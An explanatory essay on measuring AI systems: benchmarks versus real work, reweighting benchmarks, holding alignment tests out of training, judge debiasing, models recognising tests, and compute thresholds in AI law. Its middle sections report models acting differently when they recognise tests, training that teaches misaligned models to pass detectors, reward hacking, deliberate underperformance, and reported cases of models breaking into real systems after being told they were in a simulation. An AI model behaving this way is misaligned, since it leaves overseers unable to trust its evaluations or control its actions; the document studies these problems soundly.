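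Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs and serves models. This makes the trend hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Suppose an agent did only these two kinds of work. If the share of monitoring rose from 10 to 40 per cent of its tasks, its overall success rate would rise from about 30 to 47 per cent without any improvement in the agent. To rule this out, a company could test each new model on the same sample of old tasks.

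An agent that fails half the time can still be worth having if people can check its work quickly. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team or 30 per cent of its computing power. These answers are opinions, though, and the programmers METR timed were also more enthusiastic about AI than their times justified.

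### Making the test more like the work

Trials and hand grading are slow, so several organisations have tried to build benchmarks that resemble real work closely enough to predict their results. OpenAI released one, GDPval, in September 2025. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human professionals 70.9 per cent of the time (Buntz, 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*).

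Results were very different on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects such as architecture, animation and web applications. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with that of a paid professional and decide whether a client would accept it. When the index was released, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

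The two tests contain different tasks, so their scores may differ. Critics of GDPval also point out that its prompts give the model all the information it needs, whereas people at work have to find much of it themselves. Under30CEO, which summarises this criticism, adds that human experts agreed with one another on only 71 per cent of the judgements in a subset of GDPval. A small difference between two models' scores could therefore depend on who graded their work.

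AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, requires models to find the information they need. Its tasks imitate projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that when the benchmark launched in 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3 per cent of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met half of the criteria. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources, and a hurried reader could easily overlook such mistakes.

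GDPx, which the research company SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where its makers expect the best models to earn the most money, such as chip design, law and cybersecurity. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12 per cent at launch and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. A field where every model scores zero can't help anyone choose between them. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in biology and cybersecurity by blocking the task. A biologist choosing a model would want the score to include those refusals, but someone measuring the model's capabilities would not.

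More realistic tests don't necessarily agree with one another. Later in November, GPT-6.2 Astra led GDPx with 19.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 16.4, the reverse of Epoch's order. If the tasks were a random sample, the margin of error for this difference would be about 7 points, so the two models may be equally good at such work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI also put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work. That comparison is slightly uneven, since Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. Tests also disagreed about an earlier pair of models. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 was clearly ahead of GPT-6 Astra on AA-Briefcase, with a rating of 1662 to 1562, but Epoch's graders found the two about equal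 in October.

The makers of GDPx support their ranking by saying it matches their own impression of the models. Many users disliked Astra, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, attributed this to how pleasant a model is to work with and argued that most of Astra's critics don't set it hard enough problems. They may be right about chip designers. But if users' impressions count as evidence when they agree with a benchmark, they should also count when they disagree with it. A better check would be for companies in these fields to use both models for a few weeks and grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

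### Reweighting a benchmark to match preferences

Researchers can change how much each existing question counts instead of writing new tasks. Suppose model A gets 90 per cent of factual questions and 40 per cent of instruction-following questions right, while model B gets 60 per cent of both. With equal weights, A leads by 65 to 60. If users prefer B, researchers can match that preference by giving the instruction-following questions three-quarters of the weight, which puts B ahead by 60 to 52.5.

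Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) do this automatically in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*. A model's new score is the weighted sum of its results on all the questions. The method adjusts the weights to reduce the same loss that developers use to fit a reward model, but it compares whole models instead of single responses.

The researchers used results from more than 4,000 models on about 21,000 questions. They learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on larger ones. In one test on models with more than 70 billion parameters, the unweighted benchmarks put 54 per cent of pairs in the preferred order, barely better than guessing. Using only the most relevant group of questions raised this to 68 per cent, and reweighting raised it to 78 per cent.

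The method needs a benchmark whose results already correlate somewhat with the preferences. In another test, the unweighted score had almost no correlation with preferences, and reweighting got 62 per cent of pairs right, no better than the best single group of questions. If no question separates the models that users like from those they don't, changing the weights can't help. The method allows negative weights, so it could use a question that preferred models tend to get wrong, but a developer could then raise a model's score by training it to answer that question incorrectly.

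Good results also required a lot of data, about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. As few as 20 well-chosen models could be enough, but Gutierrez and colleagues identified them only by trying many groups and seeing which worked. They also had no large collection of users' preferences between models, so they simulated these preferences with reward models. The experiment therefore shows that one can reweight a benchmark to match a reward model's ranking. If that reward model overrates long answers, the new weights may favour models that write them. Someone with data on real users' preferences among a few hundred models could use the method to rank new models before users have tried them, but would then need to check some of those predictions against users' choices.

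### Where scores and results agree

Benchmarks have been better at separating models that are far apart in ability than models that are close. Models with openly available weights score below the best closed ones on both GDPx and Epoch's cybersecurity index. They also did worse on Epoch's office tasks, struggling even with well-defined work. A buyer can probably trust the scores when choosing between a leading model and one that trails on every benchmark, but needs to try both models when choosing between Astra and Fable.

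Private tasks may also predict results better than public ones, though the evidence here comes from only one pair of models. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Claude Fable 5 on GDPval's public tasks but lost to it on Mercor's private version. The private ranking matched that of the Remote Labor Index, where human judges of freelance projects accepted 15.8 per cent of Fable's work and 8.3 per cent of Opus's.

Fable's 15.8 per cent is more than six times the best result at the index's release, so the gap between test scores and paid work is narrowing. Some of the gain, however, came from better software around the models. In Epoch's October test, the leading models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, which most resemble benchmark questions. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Hong and colleagues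 report that Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work.

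## Keeping a check that training does not touch

Results from real use can expose a faulty benchmark, but only if developers have not already trained the model to do well on those results. A test is informative because good and bad models tend to get different scores. Training on the score pushes every model towards a high one. Some models get there by improving and others by learning to pass in some other way, and the score no longer shows which happened. (A sound proof checker is exempt, since the only way to pass is to write a valid proof.)

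A *held-out proxy* is a measure that developers keep out of training so that it can still reveal failure. A measure left out of the reward can still miss failures. OpenAI's A/B test, for example, missed GPT-4o's flattery because it recorded much the same reactions as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks used in training. An ensemble of reward models doesn't provide an independent check either, because developers train the policy against every model in it.

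Developers therefore have to choose between using each good measure to improve the model and using it to audit the model. The more they use it for improvement, the less they learn from the audit.

### The case for holding a test back

The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for keeping tests out of training. Suppose 10 per cent of a developer's training ideas would produce an aligned model, and the developer has a test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned models fail. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. If the developer runs the test only after training and tries another idea whenever a model fails, the first model to pass has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. Since 18 per cent of models pass, this takes between five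 and six training runs on average.

Suppose the developer penalises failure during training instead. The post assumes that a tiny change to a misaligned model's internal numbers is enough to make it pass the test. Training will probably make that change. Every model then passes, and the chance that the final one is aligned stays at about 10 per cent.

The post compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If you stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence, the first person who can do it probably speaks French. But if you put the sentence and the prize on a poster, people will look up the translation.

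Holding a test back from training doesn't help much if the test is weak or good ideas are rare. The post acknowledges that if 1 per cent of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has just a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. A commenter adds that the ideas will probably succeed or fail together. Suppose it is equally likely that each idea works 20 per cent of the time or that none ever works. The average success rate is still 10 per cent, but a developer who keeps going until some model passes gets an aligned one only about 35 per cent of the time. A long run of failures should make the developer suspect that none of the ideas works.

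### When training on the measure is better

The argument for holding back assumes that training on the test leaves the share of aligned models where it was. But a good measure might raise that share. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of answers that looked correct, their models improved. Bayes' rule shows what the developer is trading:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

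In the example, holding the test back gives odds of 1/9 × 9, or even odds, that a model that passes is aligned. If training on the test makes every model pass, the factor of 9 drops to 1 and passing is no longer evidence of alignment. Training on the test is still the better choice if it has raised the share of aligned models above 50 per cent.

The effect of training on a measure of honesty may depend on when it happens. Early in training, a weak model may be able to satisfy the measure only by being honest, and the habit may last. A capable model late in training could learn what the measure detects. The developer's budget also matters, because a developer who can afford only one large run cannot discard failures and so gains more from improving the first attempt than one who can start again.

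This makes a blanket rule against training on alignment measures hard to defend. The case for keeping some measures out of training is much stronger, because a developer who trains on all of them cannot find out whether the training worked. The measures to keep out are those least likely to fail in the same way as the ones used in training. Developers could test for shared failures by training against one method of detecting misbehaviour, then measuring how much worse the other methods become at detecting the misbehaviour that remains.

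### Many requirements, some of them unseen

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua turn this into a mathematical framework called Aligned-PAC. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard theory of when a model that does well on sampled examples will also do well on new ones. The two researchers ask whether a model that meets the requirements it was trained on will likewise meet others.

Each requirement has its own loss, data source and pass mark. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how far the car departs from human driving on ordinary roads, and another might limit collisions in hazardous scenes. Once the car meets the first requirement, imitating people more closely brings no further benefit, so better imitation cannot make up for hitting obstacles, as it could with a single average loss.

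Let r be the model's true average loss on a requirement and τ the pass mark, both between 0 and 1. The penalty is zero if r is at or below τ, and (r − τ)² otherwise. A car with a loss of 0.4 against a pass mark of 0.1 has a penalty of 0.09. The *misalignment gap* is

average penalty over all requirements − average penalty over the training requirements.

A large gap means the training results make the model look better than it is. A small gap is reassuring only if the penalty on the training requirements is also small, because a model that fails all the requirements equally badly has no gap.

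### How many fresh requirements a check needs

Nobody can test every requirement, so the first theorem gives a sample size. The evaluator draws N requirements at random from the whole population and scores the model on k fresh examples of each. The evaluator then does the same with N random draws from the training requirements and subtracts one average penalty from the other. The result is within ε of the true gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

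N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up.

For an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. Since ln 80 is about 4.382, N is 35.06/0.01, or 3,506 fresh requirements. With 10 examples for each requirement on each side, the total is 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 fresh examples.

The formula allows each average to be wrong by up to 0.05. Half of that covers random variation in which requirements the evaluator draws, and the other half covers a bias from using only 10 examples. In a small sample, a model exactly at the pass mark will sometimes score above it and sometimes below, but the penalty counts only the scores above it, so on average the model looks slightly worse than it is.

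The penalties are squares, so a model that missed the pass mark by 0.3 on every unseen requirement would have an average penalty of only 0.09. With an error of 0.1, the check could easily show no gap. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 350,563 fresh requirements and about 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a method that needs roughly 100 times as many examples for ten times the precision, instead of 1,000 times as many. They also prove that no method can improve on that rate in general.

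A developer who only wants a yes or no can use a much smaller check. The developer draws 60 requirements, tests the model on 35 examples of each (2,100 in total), and accepts it only if it passes all 60. A model that falls short of the pass mark by more than 0.1 on more than 10 per cent of requirements will be accepted at most 5 per cent of the time. A model that only just meets the pass marks will probably fail by chance, so the check suits models that comfortably exceed them.

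### Is there one fixed population of requirements?

Both checks assume that someone can draw requirements at random from a single fixed population that represents what people want. A developer has to build that population first, and the guarantee covers only the requirements the developer included. If OpenAI had drawn 3,506 requirements from its April 2025 release tests, none would have concerned flattery.

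A program could also write thousands of requirements by varying 50 basic ideas. The theorem would hold for that program's output, but the evaluator would have learned about only those 50 ideas. A vital requirement that makes up one part in 10,000 of the population has only about a 30 per cent chance of appearing among 3,506 draws, and would hardly affect the average if it did. The developer can give it more weight, but only if they know it is vital.

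Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and look for missing ones by studying a model's failures. They warn that the agent and the model may share blind spots. An agent that adapts to the model also changes the population as it goes, which violates the theorems' assumptions.

The theorems apply to a model that the developer finished before the check. Comparing 20 finished models on the same requirements raises N only from 3,506 to 5,903, because the 5 per cent risk of error is divided among them. But if the developer reads the results, adjusts the training and tests again, the old requirements have started to influence the model, and the next check needs new ones. Discarding failures and trying again has the same weakness if the developer uses each failure to choose the next idea.

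Because of these limits, the framework is more useful for driving, where law and accident records supply many requirements, than for a general chat model. The sample sizes are still a helpful warning that a few dozen requirements, even drawn from a perfect population, would be too few to measure the gap precisely.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few human labels

Having experts score 70,120 examples would be very expensive. An AI judge could score them cheaply, but its biases would affect the result. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that we cannot determine from a judge's comparisons alone how much of its preference is for quality and how much is for presentation. Separating the two takes an extra assumption, a few trusted labels to test that assumption, or comparisons designed to vary how the same item is presented.

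*Prediction-powered inference*, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines many cheap predictions with a small number of trusted labels:

estimate = judge's average on the large sample − average of (judge's score − human score) on the small sample

The subtracted term measures the judge's bias. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 replies from a chat model and accepts 81 per cent of them. Experts label a separate random sample of 400 replies, which the judge also scores.

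| | Experts accept | Experts reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 276 | 44 |
| Judge rejects | 12 | 68 |

The judge accepts 320 of the 400 replies, or 80 per cent, and the experts accept 288, or 72 per cent. The judge is therefore about 8 points too generous, and the corrected estimate is 81 − 8 = 73 per cent. The margin of error depends on how much the judge's errors vary:

1.96 × √(0.1336/400 + 0.1539/10,000) ≈ 0.037

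Here 0.1336 is the variance of the difference between the judge's and the experts' scores, and 0.1539 is the variance of the judge's scores on the large sample.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 81% | ±0.8 points |
| Experts alone | 72% | ±4.4 points |
| Both combined | 73% | ±3.7 points |

The judge alone gives by far the smallest margin of error, but its estimate is almost certainly wrong. Combining the judge with the expert labels gives the same precision as about 577 expert labels alone. Later versions of the method also adjust the judge's weight, which would raise that number to about 650 here.

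*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested the method on comparisons between translation systems, using collections in which every translation already had a human score. With one AI judge, 95 per cent confidence intervals based on the judge's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30 per cent of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95 per cent of the time and were narrower than those based on human scores alone. With very few human scores, the usual formula can produce intervals that are too narrow.

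The labelled answers have to come from the model under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined the shortcut of measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. On biology questions, the judges were far better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. In that case study, the shortcut could lead evaluators to conclude with confidence that the better model was the worse one. The same danger applies to two versions of one model, because training may change the kinds of mistakes the model makes.

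The method treats the human labels as correct, but Wen and colleagues found that training a model can make people accept more of its wrong answers. If the experts in the example were hurried, the correction would carry their errors into the final estimate.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how far any correction of this kind can go. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, they prove that no unbiased method can stretch n labels further than

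n / (1 − ρ²),

however many replies the judge reads. In the example ρ² is about 0.40, so 400 labels can do the work of at most 670. The judge agrees with the experts on 86 per cent of replies, which sounds better than the saving it provides.

Their main theorem shows that if a judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the labels. For example, suppose the model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also 90 per cent accurate. Out of 100 answers, 10 are wrong and the judge makes 10 mistakes. If it catches every wrong answer, its mistakes must all be rejections of right answers, so half of its rejections are wrong. The labels are then worth 1.8 times as many labels used without the judge. If its mistakes are evenly divided between right and wrong answers, the figure is only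 1.25.

This limit matters most for a new model that is better than every available judge. Judges have improved greatly since 2024, but so have the models they evaluate, and the theorem depends only on how the two compare. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on exam questions and chat replies, the possible gain with yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting judges give probabilities instead helped somewhat.

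The upper limit is higher for tasks that are much easier to check than to do. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 20. A developer could save many labels when checking whether a reply follows a formatting rule, but would probably save far fewer when checking difficult medical advice.

### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, larger samples and expert labels don't help, because they record the same good behaviour. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2 per cent of real conversations, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and never breaks the rule in those. The tests will show a rate of 0.4 per cent, however many the evaluator runs.

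*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read transcripts from both and answered up to five questions about where they came from. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

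The choice of transcripts may explain some of this. Ordinary chats made up 76 per cent of the tests but only 56 per cent of the real transcripts, so a model that called every chat a test and everything else real would have scored about 0.60. The real transcripts also came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's traffic. The researchers asked the models directly, which shows whether they can recognise a test when prompted, but not whether they think about being tested unprompted or act on it.

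Evidence is mixed on whether models act on their awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than 1 per cent in how often they complied, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested and its safety-related behaviour changed.

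Developers have begun to report the problem. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic says that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seem largely able to separate tests from real use. The company has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. It was more cautious about Claude Haiku 4.5, declining to publish full results from tests that tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime (quoted in Willison, 2025). The tests were variations on three scenarios, the model often said it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency.

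A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. By August 2026 Anthropic had disclosed cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after evaluators told them they were in a simulation. In a later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty such incidents had created.

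How much it matters that a model can recognise a test therefore depends on the test. It matters less for a mathematics score, since a model usually has little reason to answer differently in real use, although it could underperform on purpose or look up the answers. It is a serious problem for a test of whether a model would deceive its developer, because the model may pass only because it recognised the scenario as a test. Li and colleagues recommend publishing how recognisable each test is alongside its results.

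Evaluators can make tests more realistic by taking real conversations, deleting the last reply and having the model being tested write its own. The earlier replies still contain traces of the model that wrote them. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, and the identity of the original model still affected how test-like the conversation seemed.

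## Writing rules around compute and capability thresholds

Tests with expert graders and fresh requirements cost too much to run on every AI model, so lawmakers have to decide which models need them. They usually set a *threshold*, a fixed value of one measured quantity above which extra duties apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, gives examples from other fields. US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and regulators watch a bank more closely once it has $250 billion in assets. The lead limit applies to the hazard itself, while a bank's assets are a proxy for the damage its failure would do.

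A good threshold shows early, cheaply and without dispute which models need scrutiny. It has to work early because some duties apply to training. Developers can estimate training compute beforehand because they have to budget for it, but they can't test a model until it exists or count its users until they release it. Outsiders also need to be able to check the measurement. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and few visibly complied.

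A *compute threshold* is a number of training operations (single additions or multiplications) above which a legal duty applies. It does well on timing and cost, but it is much less certain that it picks out the right models.

### The numbers in four laws

The table compares the European Union's AI Act, a revoked order by President Biden, and two state laws.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Can a developer rebut it? | Who can change the number? |
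|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Yes, in exceptional cases | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | No procedure | The Secretary of Commerce |
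| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents; above $500 million in revenue, also publish a safety framework | No procedure | The state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10^26, with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | No procedure | The state legislature |

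The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk. The developer may argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it does not, and the Commission then decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds listed in Annex XIII of the Act, including the size of the dataset, benchmark results and a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses. The American laws are simpler to apply because they leave less to argue about, but they have no comparable way to add a dangerous model trained with less computation.

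The thresholds also differ in how quickly officials can correct them. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary as algorithms and hardware improve. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York puts an office in its financial regulator in charge of overseeing developers, but the threshold is written into the statute. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that set its threshold at $100 million in training costs.

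### Should computation decide which models to examine?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend computation as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and further scrutiny, such as model evaluations, whose results should guide any safeguards. They expect regulators to update the threshold and add other measures. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes a similar case with more attention to small companies. Someone has to choose which models to evaluate, and evaluating all of them would burden start-ups that could never afford to train a leading model. Since computation costs money, a high threshold mostly affects companies that can pay for the tests.

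Suppose, using invented figures, that developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of them dangerous, and that a proper evaluation costs $500,000. Evaluating every model would cost $500 million. If a compute filter selects 50 models, including 16 of the dangerous ones, the evaluations cost $25 million and four dangerous models go unexamined. The saving is worthwhile if those four could do only modest harm, but not if any of them could help start a pandemic.

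The computer scientist Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of these thresholds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her as arguing that the relationship between training computation and risk changes as methods improve, and that a model trained with more computation may be less risky than one trained with less. Much of what a system can do also depends on how people use it after training.

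Heim and Koessler agree with critics of compute thresholds that computation can be a poor proxy for risk. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a filter with known errors is better than the available alternatives, which depends on what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on certain uses is substantive and needs a careful weighing of costs and benefits. A duty to register a model is a process rule. It lets the government know who is training what, and if it applies to the wrong company, that company does some unnecessary paperwork.

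This defence of registration is convincing, but it gets weaker as duties become more expensive. Casper and colleagues also count independent risk assessments as process regulation, and those require far more than paperwork. Their argument deals mainly with models that a rule includes by mistake. Models that the rule wrongly leaves out can do harm too, especially if officials treat the register as a complete list of the models worth watching.

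Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone, and say it may work best as an initial filter if lawmakers use it at all. They recommend starting from the purpose of the rule. Lawmakers can exempt companies with low revenue if they want to spare start-ups, look at tests of dangerous abilities if they want to prevent misuse, and count users if they want to limit disruption across society. Bommasani and colleagues warn against relying on a company's general size, because DeepSeek was small when it built an influential model and many very large companies are only trying AI out. California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem by applying its revenue test only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold.

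### The same ability for less computation

A fixed number of operations buys more ability every year because developers find better algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year. An ability that first took 10^26 operations would then take

10^26 / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

two years later. That is less than a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirty-sixth of California's. It would fall below the EU's number after about 15 months.

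The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. At threefold a year, the same ability would still need 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, just above the European threshold. An older projection by the think tank CNAS estimated that the cost of training to a given level would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware. On any of these estimates, a threshold that covers the first model with a dangerous ability won't cover later ones with the same ability unless somebody lowers it.

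The most capable new models don't always use the most computation. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI's GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 operations for pretraining (learning to predict text) if it had followed the trend of earlier versions. Epoch AI estimates that it used less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

The clearest evidence came in December 2026 from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, relates that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. In his own post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan adds that some of the models below that figure advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of the computation used for Claude models have typically been too high.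 He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under California's definition, however capable it is, so the state's requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model doesn't apply to it. Anthropic may publish one anyway, but then the public is relying on the company's choice. The EU's threshold is only 10^25 operations, so it probably still covers many of these models.

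The disclosure also weakens a common argument for compute thresholds, that outsiders can check them. Companies that run data centres may be able to verify how much computation a customer used, but outside analysts who had to infer it from public information got it wrong.

### How many models each number captures

Although better algorithms let dangerous models stay under a compute threshold, the number of models over it is rising as budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26 (90 per cent confidence intervals). Epoch AI also concludes from its own projections that a regulator must either cope with many more models or keep raising the threshold.

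Both forecasts depend on estimates of how much computation existing models used. If those estimates are too high for other companies as well as for Anthropic, fewer models will cross each threshold than forecast.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast is that this would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. A regulator with a fixed staff could plan around that number, and would not need to ask the legislature to raise the threshold each time the leading companies built larger data centres.

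Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch new abilities when they first appear should rise as the largest models grow, so that attention stays on them. One meant to control an ability already known to be dangerous should fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to drop to about 4.6 × 10^23 within three years, and would then also cover many harmless models. Transformer acknowledges this dilemma but does not try to resolve it. One number cannot serve both purposes for long, and for a known danger, testing for the ability itself is more direct.

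### Computation that the count leaves out

Compute totals can also mislead because rules often leave out some of the work done outside pretraining. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers now put much more compute into other steps, such as reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data. They also use *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output.

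Suppose a developer trains a large model with 9 × 10^25 operations, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a small model with 5 × 10^24. The small model alone is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the total for both is 9.5 × 10^25, more than nine times the threshold. There are reasonable arguments for either way of counting, and a company will prefer the one that gives the smaller number.

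Computation after training is even harder to include in a threshold. A model can do better on a difficult question by reasoning for longer or through best-of-n sampling. In Ansari's illustration, a system trained with 10^24 operations uses a lot of extra computation on each question to reach an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations. None of the thresholds in his survey, which includes the EU Act and the Biden order, counts this extra computation. He also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to stay under a threshold: using extra computation when the model is run, fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an already trained model.

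Transformer suggests also counting reinforcement learning or computation during use. That works for reinforcement learning, which the developer carries out before release. Computation during use is spread over millions of separate requests, often on another company's machines, and grows with a model's popularity. A harmless model with many users could exceed any threshold, while a criminal who used a lot of computation on one dangerous question would add little to the total. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy. He found that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 possible controls on computation during use, but that none of the controls is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

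### Limiting pretraining loss instead

In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. A lower loss means a better model. Zvi recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki wants developers to compare models this way and base shared safety standards on the results. Unlike computation, the loss also reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. But companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

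Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家 reports the figures he used for OpenAI's models, which list pretraining loss alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
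| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also expects developers to game such a limit. They could put more effort into reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach a model to chase its score or pursue the wrong goals. A badly chosen regulatory proxy could therefore make faults in training proxies more likely. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has a stake in which limit the industry adopts, but GPT-4.5's position in the table doesn't depend on Kaplan's motives.

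### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

A *capability threshold* is a level of measured ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments of roughly this kind at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Their frameworks use different names for the levels. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for safeguards before release when a model reaches "High" capability, and also during development when it reaches "Critical". Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels" and runs early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one. Each company sets its own thresholds and can change them without a legislature's approval.

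Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, explains how developers connect tests with these decisions. They first name a dangerous capability, such as helping people without expertise build a biological weapon, then test for it and decide how to respond to the results. The most realistic tests simulate a large part of the threat. Evaluators might ask novices to carry out the main steps of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

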